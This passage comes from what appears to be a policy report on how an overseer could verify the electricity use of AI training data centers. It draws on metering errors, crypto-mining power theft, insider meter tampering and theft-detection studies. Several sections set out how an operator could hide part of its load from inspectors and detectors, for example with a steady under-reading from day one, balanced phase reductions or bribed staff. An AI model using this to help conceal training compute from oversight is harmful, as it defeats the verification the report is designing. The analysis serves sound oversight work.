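*Annual Performance Assurance Report 2014-2015* (Anderson, 2015) gives results for one type of fault, incorrect technical details of the meter. Inspectors reported 44 cases that year, down from 86 the year before, and only one was in category 1. These figures are old and are counts rather than a failure rate, but they suggest that paperwork errors were far more common than errors that had already reached the accounts.

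Other problems inspectors raised that year included programming errors in meters, badly wrong clocks, missing transformer certificates and poor records of commissioning (the tests that show a new installation works). Inspectors could not get into some sites. An overseer would need a right of entry, with a penalty for refusing access. It might also want to arrive unannounced, whereas the British procedure has a form for giving notice of a visit.

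Site visits now have a smaller role for most customers. For customers of ordinary retail suppliers, Elexon's *Risk Operating Plan 2026/27* (2026) calls for a small sample of visits along with desktop audits. For the part of the market that includes power stations and the largest connections, it gives priority to sites that inspectors have not visited in recent years, and Elexon's staff check every day for large changes in metered volumes. Elexon's *Risk Evaluation Register 2026/27* (2026) still lists metering installation and maintenance as one of the main risk areas. According to the Association of Meter Operators' *Code of Practice 4 (CoP4)*, Elexon has also been calibrating a sample of older meters since February 2026 to see how their accuracy declines with age, but only meters under codes for connections much smaller than 200 MW.

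Sampling suits a market with millions of meters but would work poorly for an overseer of data centers that train large models. If inspectors chose 2 percent of sites at random each year, a given site would have about a 90 percent chance (0.98⁵) of going five years without a visit. There are few enough of these data centers for an overseer to visit all of them.

The market's tolerance for error is also larger than an overseer could accept. In 2014/15 the auditor of the British settlement system gave a clean opinion because the errors it found came to less than 1.5 terawatt-hours (TWh). A 200 MW data center uses 1.75 TWh in a year. The 20 MW that the operator hid in the earlier example comes to 0.175 TWh a year, so the auditor could have found it and still given a clean opinion.

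Such an error would stand out more when measured in money. Market participants raised 79 formal disputes about settlement errors that year, and the 48 that succeeded were worth about £10.3 million in total. The $10.5 million of electricity that the operator hid would have been one of the largest errors in dispute. But somebody has to notice an error before anyone can dispute it. When meters in a British region record less energy than entered it, Elexon's system spreads the difference across all the suppliers there, so no single company sees the whole loss.

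Under Johnston's definition, a seal is defeated only if the inspection fails to detect the attack, so inspection statistics count sites with successful attacks as having passed. A low fault rate is therefore good evidence that honest mistakes and careless interference are rare, but it is almost no evidence against tampering by an operator with expert help.

### A transformer ratio that stayed wrong

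Toronto Hydro's wrong multiplier, mentioned earlier, shows roughly how large an honest error can grow. At the illustrative price of $60 per MWh, the $37.8 million that the distributor overpaid would buy 630,000 MWh, or about 36 MW running continuously for two years. That is nearly twice the load that the operator hid in the example. The real price was different, so these figures indicate only the scale of the error.

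This happened without anyone defeating a seal or opening a cabinet, and it cost Toronto Hydro, a professional electricity company, money every month. But Toronto Hydro supplies an entire city, and 36 MW is easier to overlook in a city's total than in a single building's bill. The operator of a 200 MW data center would soon notice an extra 36 MW.

The customer might be slower to report an error in its favor. The utility would then have to find the mistake itself, most easily by comparing the ratio on the transformer's nameplate with the one in the billing system. An overseer can make the same comparison on its first visit, and can also check the meter reading against the power the declared chips should use. A ratio entered at half its true value would leave a gap far too large for cooling or idle servers to explain.

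### Metering failures at data centers

The error at Meta's data center in Clonee happened because the network company had not registered some meters. A water utility in Georgia made a similar mistake at a data center campus that Quality Technology Services (QTS) was building in Fayette County.

In May 2025 the county's water system wrote to QTS about two meters on the 615-acre site. According to Fortune's (2026) description of the letter, one had been installed without the county's knowledge and the other was not connected to QTS's billing account. E&E News' *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* reports that QTS had used nearly 30 million gallons without initially paying and owed nearly $150,000.

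A year later, the county gave a milder account in *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026). It called its own letter unclear and explained that, while moving 33,000 customers to smart meters, it had discovered that some meters were still connected to the old system instead of the new one that handled billing. The statement does not repeat the claim that a meter had been installed without the county's knowledge. The Citizen's *Behind Fayette's QTS Water Controversy* also reports that officials blamed the letter's confusing wording for the belief that QTS had tapped the water supply improperly. Nothing in these accounts shows that anyone tampered with a meter.

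The accounts also differ on how the problem was discovered. E&E News reports that the utility investigated after residents of a nearby subdivision complained of low water pressure. The county says the change of meters revealed the problem and denies that the project affects residents' water pressure.

Even the length of the gap is disputed. A county official named Tigert put it at about four months, while QTS said 9 to 15 months, according to Tom's Hardware. The 30 million gallons would average 7.5 million a month over four months, or 2 million a month over 15. The utility could bill QTS without knowing which was right because it needed only the total, and QTS paid promptly. An overseer trying to determine when a training run started would have needed the monthly figures, which could not be recovered later if nobody had read the meter at the time.

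The published amounts do not quite agree either. The county says it charged its construction rate of $6.46 per 1,000 gallons. At that rate, $150,000 would pay for only about 23 million gallons.

Tigert said that her department had one employee for both inspections and plan reviews. The county did not fine QTS. "They're our largest customer, and we have to be partners," she explained. A data center may well be its electric utility's largest customer too. The public learned of the unbilled water about a year after the county wrote to QTS, when a resident obtained the letter through a records request. An agreement on AI training would need to require the utility to report such a failure to the overseer as soon as it found one.

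## Recorded cases of electricity theft and falsified metering

The failures at Clonee and in Fayette County involved honest mistakes. When customers have deliberately hidden a load, police and utilities have often published how large it was, how long it ran and how it was discovered. Cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for hidden AI training, because a mining farm is also a building full of computers that draws steady power day and night. The computers repeat a calculation that occasionally earns new coins, and electricity is the main running cost.

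### Miners in rented shops and houses

Malaysia's deputy home minister said in July 2026 that the authorities had seized over 75,000 crypto mining machines and arrested 629 people since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). He told parliament that the exact count was 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids up to May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026).

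That is about 25 machines per raid. Each machine draws roughly 2.5 kW, judging by a 200-machine farm rated at about 500 kW in a former factory in Dagestan, in southern Russia, according to Москва 24's *На бывшем заводе в Дагестане обнаружили незаконную майнинг-ферму с 200 аппаратами* (2026). At that rate, the average Malaysian raid removed about 60 kW. All the machines seized nationwide in more than four years would together draw about 190 MW, slightly less than the single 200 MW data center in the earlier example.

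Malaysia's state-owned utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), identified 13,827 premises where cryptocurrency miners stole power between 2020 and August 2025. TNB lost at least 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The average site cost TNB about $80,000. The 20 MW that the operator hid in the example would cost a utility about 130 times that amount in one year.

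These totals cover only detected sites, and they depend on how hard the authorities looked. Detected thefts rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, but TNB attributes part of the increase to joint raids, according to The Star's *Power theft soars 300% as illegal mining booms* (2025).

*Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid*, a Bloomberg report by Weeks, Chan and Ismail, describes how illegal miners are detected from outside their buildings. Drones look for unexpected heat, police use handheld sensors to pick up irregular power use, and residents complain about strange bird noises, which turn out to be a recording that covers the sound of the machines. Miners respond by fitting heat shields and moving between empty buildings. According to CryptoPotato's *Malaysia Hit By $1B Power Theft*, the utility TNB is also installing meters at its distribution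 substations, which would let it compare the energy sent into a neighborhood with the energy it bills there.

In July 2026, in a case of typical size, police in the state of Johor arrested three men and seized 71 mining machines from three houses and a shop that the group had rented through a third party. The machines had been running for about a month on power that bypassed the utility's meters, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). Together they would have drawn about 180 kW.

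Penalties can be small compared with the utility's losses. A court in Ipoh fined a bitcoin miner 20,000 ringgit in 2022 for bypassing a meter, according to the Energy Commission's *Individual Found Guilty of Electricity Theft for Bitcoin Mining Activities Fined RM20,000.00* (2022). The average site in TNB's figures cost the utility about 330,000 ringgit.

Thai investigators seized dozens of machines from abandoned houses near Bangkok in March 2025 and valued the stolen electricity at around $327,000, according to the German broadcaster DW.

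### Larger farms in Russia and Kazakhstan

Russian cases involve larger loads. The state-controlled grid company Rosseti lost over 1.3 billion rubles to illegal cryptocurrency mining in 2024 and stopped 130 illegal connections, according to ForkLog's *Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining Costs Russia Over 1.3 Billion Rubles in 2024*. The largest connection, in Novosibirsk, supplied more than 3,200 mining machines, which would draw about 8 MW.

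A load of that size needs heavy electrical equipment, and some miners have supplied their own. Rosseti reported in 2020 that miners had built unauthorized substations to connect hidden farms to its grid and had tampered with meters, according to CoinDesk's *Illegal Miners in Russia Stole $6.6M Worth of Electricity* (2020). Many of the farms had no supply contract, so the utility had no customer meter readings to check for irregularities.

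The grid can still give such a farm away. In Makhachkala, the capital of Dagestan, engineers noticed a badly overloaded line leaving a substation with two transformers of 6.3 MVA each. They traced the trouble to a mining farm and put the losses at about 70 percent, according to ForkLog's *Illegal Mining Farm Overloads Power Grid in Makhachkala*. If those losses are a share of the energy entering the line, the utility was billing for less than a third of it. The test is an energy balance:

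unexplained share = (energy in − energy billed − expected losses) ÷ energy in

A farm on a small local line makes this share very large. An energy balance also led investigators to a smaller farm in the Bryansk region. Rosseti Centre (2026) reported that staff of a Rosseti subsidiary found 42 machines in an abandoned building while inspecting places with high losses. The farm had used almost 226,000 kWh without a meter, about as much as it would use in three months at full load.

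Most theft is far smaller. In the first half of 2026, Rosseti Centre (2026) and a sister company recorded 1,479 cases of all kinds, totaling 34.2 million kWh, about what the 200 MW data center would use in a week.

Kazakhstan found larger sites. In three days in February, apparently in 2022, officials cut off 34 illegally operating mining sites with a total capacity of 202 MW, or about 6 MW each on average, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. Forkast reported that a related campaign stopped 106 farms, of which 55 closed voluntarily, and seized over 67,000 pieces of equipment. Some of the miners had connected illegally, while others had evaded taxes or customs duties. A mining farm can be illegal and still have an accurate meter, so the 202 MW cannot count as falsified load.

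### Tampering with the metering

Miners who bypass the meter need to hide the whole site. A data center's position is closer to that of miners who falsify a meter, who can operate as ordinary customers.

In Zhytomyr, Ukraine, a man rented a workshop, set up a mining farm and fitted the meter with a device that could remotely stop it from recording. Investigators found 90 kW of running equipment that the meter did not register, according to the Prosecutor General's Office's *The organizer of the mining farm "cheated" electricity for UAH 2.3 million*. Prosecutors put the theft at over 365,000 kWh between October 2024 and June 2025. That is about 4,060 hours at 90 kW, or just over 60 percent of the period, so the meter may have worked normally for part of the time, and an inspector who tested it then would have found it accurate.

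In November 2026, utility staff found 150 machines at a cryptocurrency farm in a hangar on an industrial site near Krasnoyarsk, Siberia. Someone had tampered with the meter, which had under-recorded consumption for about half a year. The missing energy came to about 5,000 MWh, according to Vesti.ru's *Ущерб от работы нелегальной криптофермы под Красноярском превысил 18 млн рублей*. That would be an average of 1.1 MW, but 150 machines should draw only about 0.4 MW. The site may have had other equipment, or the utility may have billed at the connection's full capacity because it could not measure actual consumption.

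The case closest to a data center's metering is a mining farm in the Syrdarya region of Uzbekistan, which operated for nearly two years, until March 2024, in a building owned by a livestock company. The mining farm's owners lowered the readings by periodically interfering with the meter's secondary circuit, according to Kun.uz's *Mining farm embezzled electricity worth 34.3 billion soums in Syrdarya* (2024). A secondary circuit normally means that instrument transformers feed the meter, as they would at a data center, so this looks like altered sensing.

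Uzbekistan's State Security Service put the theft at 39.3 million kWh, an average load of about 2.2 MW. But it listed only 107 machines, which would draw roughly 0.3 MW and could have used only about a seventh of the stolen energy. Either the farm was once much larger or one of the figures is wrong. The case shows that the method has worked on a commercial supply for long enough to cover several training runs, but the size of the load is uncertain.

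Ukraine's security service, the SBU, reported that cryptocurrency miners in the Dnipropetrovsk region connected over 350 machines, or about 0.9 MW, to a nearby power facility and interfered with its automated metering for three months. A mining farm in an Odesa warehouse took its power from a state-owned facility that serves transport, according to the SBU's *SSU dismantles clandestine cryptocurrency mining center that stole millions worth of electricity*. In such thefts, the miner's consumption can be hidden in a much larger customer's bill. An overseer may need to check the neighbors' meters as well as the operator's, particularly if a neighboring company belongs to the same corporate group as the operator.

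### Help from inside

The best-known insider case involved ordinary customers. In 2009 an electric utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI to help investigate widespread theft it linked to its new smart meters. KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a news site about computer crime, obtained the FBI's May 2010 bulletin to the industry.

The FBI believed that utility employees and former employees of the meter's manufacturer were reprogramming meters for cash and training others to do it. They charged $300 to $1,000 for a household meter and about $3,000 for a commercial one. The altered meters typically cut the customer's bill by 50 to 75 percent. They showed no physical damage and kept sending readings, so they appeared to work normally. Because the utility read them remotely, its staff had fewer reasons to visit.

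The utility eventually checked a sample of meters and found that about 10 percent had altered settings, which is strong evidence that the practice was common. The FBI, relying on confidential sources, estimated that the losses could reach $400 million a year, but this figure is not a total of proven thefts.

The defenses that keep outsiders away from a meter would not have stopped these people, because an employee can have the right tools, a lawful reason to open the cabinet and the password. At $60 per MWh, the $3,000 charged for a commercial meter would buy about two and a half hours of the 20 MW in the example. Bribing the staff who look after a data center's meter would surely cost more, but even a thousand times that price would be less than a third of the value of one year's hidden energy.

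Power companies in East Kazakhstan were suspected of secretly supplying mining farms for two years with electricity meant for households and public facilities, making an illegal profit of 9 billion tenge, according to Narikbaeva in *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms*. The investigation was still open when she wrote.

The country's Financial Monitoring Agency said the supply exceeded "50 megawatt-hours", which cannot be right as a total. The 200 MW data center would use that much in 15 minutes, and the profit would be 180,000 tenge per kWh. If the agency meant a load of 50 MW, two years of supply would be 876,000 MWh and the profit about 10 tenge per kWh, which is believable. At 50 MW, this would be the largest secret computing load with insider help among these cases. The companies allegedly hid who received the power, and the farms' own meters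 may have been accurate.

A Russian proposal would reduce the risk of such collusion. In September 2026 the country's antitrust service proposed barring power companies from running cryptocurrency mining facilities or owning property used for mining, according to CNews' *Электростанциям и электросетям в России запретят владеть имуществом для майнинга криптовалют* (2026). An agreement on AI could address the same risk by requiring the overseer to obtain outside measurements wherever a utility and a data center share an owner.

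Transmission companies can be defrauded without meter tampering. Ukrainian prosecutors accuse two business figures of taking electricity worth 168 million hryvnias from the national grid operator, Ukrenergo, without paying, and a Ukrenergo official of abusing his position to help them, according to the Prosecutor General's Office's *The scheme of illegal acquisition of electricity*. A separate group, which included the heads of companies that supply industrial consumers, allegedly cost Ukrenergo 447 million hryvnias ($10.1 million) through purchasing schemes between 2022 and 2025, according to the SBU's *SSU, National Police, and Prosecutor General’s Office expose fraudsters*. That sum is close to the annual value of the hidden 20 MW. People who only want money may find it easier to exploit contracts and payments than to falsify a large customer's meter, in which case the load data would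 remain accurate.

### The cases by scale

The table lists individual cases in order of load, with Puerto Rico last because its scheme covered many small customers. It gives two loads where published figures conflict. Where only the number of machines is known, the load estimate assumes 2.5 kW per machine. A dash marks an unknown value.

| Case | Load | Type of falsification | Insiders | Duration | What exposed it |
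|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhytomyr, Ukraine | 0.09 MW | Altered meter | – | Up to 9 months | – |
| Bryansk, Russia | 0.1 MW | Load without a meter | – | About 3 months | Inspection of places with high losses |
| Johor, Malaysia | 0.18 MW at four premises | Load ahead of the meter | – | 1 month | – |
| Dnipropetrovsk, Ukraine | 0.9 MW | Altered metering system | – | 3 months | Security service |
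| Krasnoyarsk, Russia | 0.4 or 1.1 MW | Altered meter | – | 6 months | Utility staff |
| Syrdarya, Uzbekistan | 0.3 or 2.2 MW | Altered sensing | – | 2 years | Security service |
| Novosibirsk, Russia | 8 MW | Illegal connection | – | – | – |
| East Kazakhstan | Probably over 50 MW, several farms | False account of who used the power | Power companies | 2 years | Financial investigators |
| Puerto Rico | Many homes and businesses | Altered meters | Utility and former manufacturer staff | – | Spot check |

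Most of the supply voltages are unknown, but except in East Kazakhstan, these loads are small enough for local distribution lines and would not usually have a transmission connection like the example's 138 kV line.

In another Ukrainian case, the SBU found almost 5,000 computers in a former warehouse of the electricity distributor in Vinnytsia, with meters that allegedly hid the real consumption. It called the site the largest underground crypto farm. If all the computers were specialized mining machines, they would draw about 12 MW, but ordinary computers would draw far less. The location raises the possibility of insider help but does not prove it.

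### No proven case above 50 MW

None of these cases is a proven falsification of metering at a transmission-connected load above 50 MW. The East Kazakhstan scheme may have exceeded 50 MW in total, but it involved several farms and no proven meter tampering.

Such fraud may be rare, since a customer that large has an expensive connection, a contract and a reputation to lose. The utility also has more reason to examine one bill for $105 million a year than thousands of small ones.

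Successful fraud may also have gone unrecorded. A utility that discovers a problem may prefer to settle privately rather than have a public dispute with a major customer, and it may not want to reveal a weakness in its meters. Robert Former, a security engineer at the meter manufacturer Itron, told KrebsOnSecurity that when such incidents happen, "the first reaction is to cover it up." Raids on mining operations are more likely to be recorded, because police and utilities publicize them to deter others.

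A short calculation shows how little an absence of cases can prove when there are few large customers. Suppose a country has 200 customers above 50 MW, each has a 1 percent chance of falsifying its load over ten years, and the utility discovers and publicizes half of the frauds. The expected number of public cases is

200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1

Suppose a country has 200 data centers, each with a 1 percent chance of committing metering fraud, and half of such frauds become public. The chance of finding no public case is then (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If only a tenth of frauds became public, it would be 82 percent. These inputs are invented, but a country could plausibly have had two such frauds and no public record of either.

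The scarcity of recorded cases probably means that large customers rarely falsify metering to save money. It is much weaker evidence about an operator that wants to conceal AI training, because hardly any large customer has yet had that reason to falsify its load. The risk under an AI agreement could therefore be substantial even if the past rate of theft is close to zero.

### How a data center differs

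Malaysian police use drones and noise complaints mostly to find out where mining machines are. These methods are much less useful to an overseer of a declared data center, who already knows the location. Heat can reveal a mining farm in a supposedly empty shop, but if a data center hides a tenth of its load, the extra heat is harder to recognize because the site is already hot.

An energy balance is more useful on a dedicated line, because a gap there points to one customer or to faulty equipment rather than to a whole neighborhood. The 20 MW would be 10 percent of the energy entering the example's line. In a region with a total load of 10,000 MW, it would be only 0.2 percent, which would easily look like an error in the estimated losses.

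The size of the load also limits how it can be hidden. The Makhachkala substation's two transformers had a combined capacity of 12.6 MVA, so it could not have supplied another 20 MW. A data center's grid connection may have 20 MW of spare capacity, but a separate secret supply would need a line and transformers that the utility or neighbors could notice or that satellite images could show.

A data-center operator is also easier to hold responsible than a miner. Malaysia made about one arrest for every five raids, and miners often rent premises through other people or leave before the police arrive. A data center is run by a named company with a contract, valuable equipment and employees who might report fraud. The threat of losing a billion-dollar site should deter far more than a 20,000-ringgit fine.

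Unlike the miners, the same company also employs electrical engineers and can pay for most of its electricity. It therefore has no need to cut its bill by 50 to 75 percent, as the altered meters in Puerto Rico did. A steady 10 percent reduction from the site's first day would leave no sudden drop for an analyst to find.

Slow detection also helps the operator. The farms in Krasnoyarsk and Syrdarya ran for six months and about two years, respectively, before anyone stopped them. A utility that discovers a theft after six months can still bill for the missing energy, but by then a 90-day training run would have finished, and its operator could have copied the model to another site.

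## Studies of theft detection from meter data

Software that searches meter readings for signs of theft might have stopped some of those farms sooner. Engineers have published many such detectors, mostly for local networks with thousands or millions of small customers. The detectors look for non-technical loss, the energy that a utility delivers but does not bill because of theft, faulty metering or wrong records. Pattern methods model normal consumption and flag customers who depart from it. Balance methods compare the sum of customers' meter readings with the reading of a meter farther up the network.

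### Pattern methods

In a pattern method, the analyst uses each customer's past readings to calculate features such as the average, the largest monthly change and the ratio to similar customers' readings. If the utility has records of confirmed theft, the analyst can use a program to find which features tend to accompany it. The program then scores every customer, and inspectors visit those with the highest scores.

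Without such records, the program can only look for customers unlike the rest. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection*, did this with half-hourly readings from 391 small and medium-sized Irish businesses over 30 days. They divided each day's 48 readings by the highest one, so that only the shape of the daily curve remained. They then measured how far apart every two curves were and gave each curve a score:

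ζ = δ ÷ (ρ + 1)

Here ρ is the number of other curves within a set distance, and δ is the distance to the nearest curve that has more such neighbors. An unusual curve has a small ρ and a large δ, so its score is high.

A customer's past readings can also serve as the standard. Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *EnThM*, average a customer's readings over a recent period and the same period a year earlier, to account for the seasons, and check new readings against the result. The check can run at every level of the network, from a single home to a neighborhood.

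### Balance methods

The energy balance described earlier can also screen a whole neighborhood. *Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain* (2023) adds a margin for error in the estimated line losses. The utility suspects theft and examines individual customers only if the neighborhood's unexplained energy exceeds that margin.

The test shows that energy is missing but does not identify who took it. To find the customer, Zheng and colleagues calculate the missing energy for each half-hour and compare its rise and fall with each customer's record. Suppose a meter records only a fraction α of the true consumption x. The record is αx and the missing energy is (1 − α)x, so

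missing energy = record × (1 − α) ÷ α

The missing energy rises and falls in proportion to the thief's own record, and a strong correlation between the two points to that customer.

The Irish businesses were presumably honest, so the experiment simulated the theft. Zheng and colleagues divided the businesses into ten areas, designated five in each as thieves, and altered the meter data for half of each thief's days in one of six ways. They scored each method by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a random thief as more suspicious than a random honest customer, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows results for three of the six alterations and for a mixture of all six.

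| Simulated theft | Correlation with missing energy | Shape of the curve | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading reduced by the same factor | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| No consumption recorded for several hours | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Random values in place of the readings | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mixture of all six types | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The shape method does no better than guessing against a uniform reduction, because dividing by the highest reading cancels the reduction. The correlation method fails on random values because they no longer follow the customer's true use. In practice the balance signal would be weaker than in this simulation, where the area meter recorded exactly the sum of the customers' true consumption, with no line losses. Zheng and colleagues also assume that a thief can rarely tamper with the area meter.

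A utility can also locate missing energy by moving part of the network from one feeder to another and checking whether the discrepancy moves with it. A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to a group of customers. *Inference of Tampered Smart Meters with Validations from Feeder-Level Power Injections* (Tang, Ten and Schneider, 2019) describes this method and demonstrates it on a virtual network with two feeders and six loads. Switching is complicated and costly, so the procedure starts only when the discrepancy exceeds 20 percent of normal consumption. The 20 MW that the operator hid in the earlier example is 10 percent of its load and would not trigger the procedure.

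### Alarms from the meter itself

Meters can also raise event flags, which don't require a long history or similar customers for comparison. *An IoT-based real-time smart metering deployment for grid optimization* describes meters in Pakistan with vibration and magnetic sensors. The meters alert the utility if somebody tries to open or tamper with them, or if their communication link fails.

*Smart Metering Systems Optimization for Non-Technical Losses Reduction* describes add-on modules for industrial customers. The modules report a loss of voltage or current in the wiring between the instrument transformers and the meter but, according to the paper, existing networks make them hard to install.

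Phase imbalance should be a particularly clear signal at a data center, which normally spreads its load almost evenly over the three phases. In the 200 MW example, a broken wire to one current transformer would make the meter read 3.6, 3.6 and 0 amperes, a pattern that no ordinary change in computing would produce.

An error that reduced all three phases equally would leave them balanced and raise no such flag. A meter with an altered program might also fail to report events, much as the reprogrammed meters in Puerto Rico kept sending normal-looking readings. Event flags are therefore better evidence of faults and clumsy interference than of expert tampering. Tang and colleagues use a meter's alarm history only to decide which customers to examine first.

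### Tests on confirmed theft

*A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Electricity Fraud Detection* (Monteiro, Castor and colleagues, 2025) used monthly readings from homes and businesses in Peru between 2019 and 2022, along with a utility's list of confirmed fraud cases. The program flagged 56 of the 15,006 customers in the test set, including 38 of the 42 that the utility had listed as fraudulent.

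That result came from a random split of the data, with three quarters used for training and the rest for testing. The split appears to have been by monthly record rather than by customer, so the program may already have seen other months from the customers it was tested on. When the researchers trained a version on data from 2019–2021 and tested it on data from 2022, the AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.510, barely better than guessing. They had also replaced their hand-chosen features with 222 automatically generated ones and blame those for the drop, so it is unclear how much the passage of time contributed. Still, a utility would have to use the program on future data, and the later-year test comes closer to that.

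*A Hybrid Stacking Ensemble Model with Multidimensional Features for Electricity Theft Detection* (Haramaini, Fitri and colleagues, 2026) reports a field trial in West Java, Indonesia. The model scored 2.36 million customers of the state utility PLN, using 30 months of consumption records from manual readings and prepaid purchases, as well as contracted capacity, payment history, phase imbalance, feeder losses and other features. Inspectors visited the 12,407 customers with the highest scores and confirmed theft at 8,933 (72 percent). Comparable inspection campaigns under the utility's older rules had confirmed theft in only 15.3 percent of cases.

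The improvement is large, but the trial may not have been fully independent of the training data. The paper gives the same number of inspections, 12,407, for the training labels and for the field trial. If some of the customers were the same, the program had already been trained on results for some of the homes it sent inspectors to. The source of the labels is also unclear, because the test set alone contains 29,387 customers marked as thieves, far more than 12,407 inspections could have confirmed.

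The table compares the rates in the two studies. The false-alarm rates follow from the published counts and percentages.

| Test | Customers | Thieves caught | Honest customers flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monteiro and colleagues, random split | 15,006 | 90% | 0.12% | 68% |
| Haramaini and colleagues, test set | About 709,000 | 95% | 1.1% | 79% |
| Haramaini and colleagues, field trial | 12,407 inspected | Unknown | Unknown | 72% |

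The field trial has no detection rate because inspectors visited only the customers at the top of the list, and nobody knows how many of the other 2.35 million were stealing. Likewise, "honest" in the first two rows means only that the utility had not confirmed any theft.

### How far results on simulated theft carry over

Most researchers have no confirmed cases of theft. Utilities rarely publish customers' readings, for privacy and security reasons, so researchers often simulate theft by altering untampered readings with a formula. *Electricity Theft Detection with self-attention* (2020) warns that such data may misrepresent real situations. A data set from the State Grid Corporation of China is an exception because it contains real theft.

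*How effective are synthetic attack models to detect real-world energy theft?* (Altamimi, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested the common formulas for simulating theft against what it describes as the only public data set of real theft. Detectors that did well on simulated theft did considerably worse on the real cases, probably because a detector can learn to recognize a formula that real thieves do not follow. *Review of Cyber-Physical Attacks and Counter Defense Mechanisms for Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (Wei, Puche Rondon and colleagues, 2018) similarly objects that researchers had judged detectors only on given examples of attacks and had ignored how thieves might behave.

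The gap matters more for an operator whose engineers could study the published detectors and avoid the patterns that trigger them. An overseer should therefore treat a detection rate from simulated theft as optimistic, even for the kind of customer in the study.

A data center is a very different kind of customer from those in *A Novel DDPM-based Ensemble Approach for Energy Theft Detection in Smart Grids* (2023), which tested its detector on four individual customers chosen to cover a wide range of sizes. The largest used several thousand kilowatt-hours, apparently per hour, while the 200 MW data center uses 200,000 kilowatt-hours per hour.

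### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when theft is rare. Suppose 1 percent of a utility's 10,000 customers steal, and a detector catches 90 percent of thieves but also flags 5 percent of honest customers. It flags 90 of the 100 thieves and 495 of the 9,900 honest customers. Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15 percent, are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

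where b is the share of customers who steal (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For 72 percent of the flags to be right, as in West Java, f would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.35 percent.

A detector's accuracy, the share of all customers it classifies correctly, can be misleading when few customers steal. If 100 of 10,000 customers were stealing, a program that called every customer honest would be 99 percent accurate and catch nobody. According to *CTGAN–ENN Resampling for Imbalanced Electricity Theft Detection*, thieves account for fewer than 10 percent of the records in the Chinese data set, so the same program would be over 90 percent accurate there. *Large-Scale Detection of Non-Technical Losses in Imbalanced Data Sets* (2016) addresses the problem by testing its models at several proportions of theft.

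Combining two kinds of evidence makes a flag more reliable. If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 77 percent of the customers flagged by both would be thieves. This is one reason to run a balance test first and examine individual customers only where energy is missing, as a detector described by Wei and colleagues does.

Suppose an overseer watches 50 data centers, one of which hides part of its load, and the error rates stay the same. It would get about 2.5 false flags and 0.9 correct ones on average, so roughly one flag in four would be right. Inspectors could easily visit three or four sites. But if the overseer ran the test every month at the same false-alarm rate, it would get about 30 false flags a year, and its inspectors and the operators might stop taking flags seriously. A flag should therefore lead to an inspection and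 should not count as a violation by itself.

### One large data center

Pattern methods are much less useful when the customer is a large data center, because a utility may serve only two or three, too few to establish what is normal. An overseer could compare sites across many utilities, for example by power per declared chip. But if sites with accurate metering differed by 10 percent because of climate and equipment, a site with 10 percent of its load hidden would look normal.

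An honest data center may also look suspicious. In Peru, the main warning signs were abrupt monthly changes, long periods of low consumption and departures from the average of similar customers. A site that finishes a training run and waits for the next could show all three. Its load depends on business decisions that the utility may not know about.

A record that is false from the first day creates the opposite problem. Monteiro and colleagues found that the average recorded consumption of fraudulent customers began a long decline around 2020–2021, while that of other customers stayed steady. If a meter recorded 90 percent of a data center's load from the start, no such decline would appear. Comparing the record with the previous year's would not help either. If P₁ is this year's true load and P₀ is last year's, then

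0.9P₁ ÷ 0.9P₀ = P₁ ÷ P₀

The error cancels, and the recorded growth is exactly right.

A balance test does not depend on the customer's past consumption. A dedicated feeder also has only one customer to suspect, so there is no need for the costly switching that led Tang and colleagues to set a 20 percent threshold. The overseer could set the threshold at 4 MW, about three times the normal disagreement between two independent meters on a 200 MW load. The hidden 20 MW, or 480 MWh a day, would be five times that threshold. A hidden load of 2 MW, enough for about 1,000 chips at 2 kW each, would stay below it.

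The balance test also shows how much power is missing. *Quantitative estimation and interpretation of non-technical loss severity in smart grids* points out that most detectors only classify customers as normal or suspicious, without estimating how much energy is missing. The balance test still depends on a trustworthy measurement at the head of the feeder.

Analysts who lack a feeder measurement can still estimate a data center's expected consumption from its contracted capacity, cooling equipment, weather and stage of construction, and compare that estimate with the meter record. This method requires neither similar customers nor an untampered history, so it partly addresses the objections to pattern methods. How well it works depends on how the operator has falsified the record.

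Suppose the declared computers draw 160 MW and the whole site draws 200 MW, or 1.25 times as much. A meter that reads 10 percent low shows 180 MW, or 1.125 times the computers' draw. That ratio is believable for an efficient site, so the analyst would need to know the cooling design well to reject it. Weather data would help little. If a hot afternoon raised the true load by 10 MW, the metered load would rise by 9 MW, and the missing megawatt could easily pass for an error in the cooling estimate. A contract for 200 MW would not show that the reading is low either, because customers often leave some of their capacity unused.

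The comparison is much stronger if the operator keeps a whole 20 MW hall out of the meter data. Satellite images or an inspector could show that the hall was finished and its cooling was running, while the meter showed no increase when it opened. Contracted capacity can also expose a gross error. Haramaini and colleagues included it in their program but left it to later work to measure each feature's contribution, so the field trial does not show how much contracted capacity helped.

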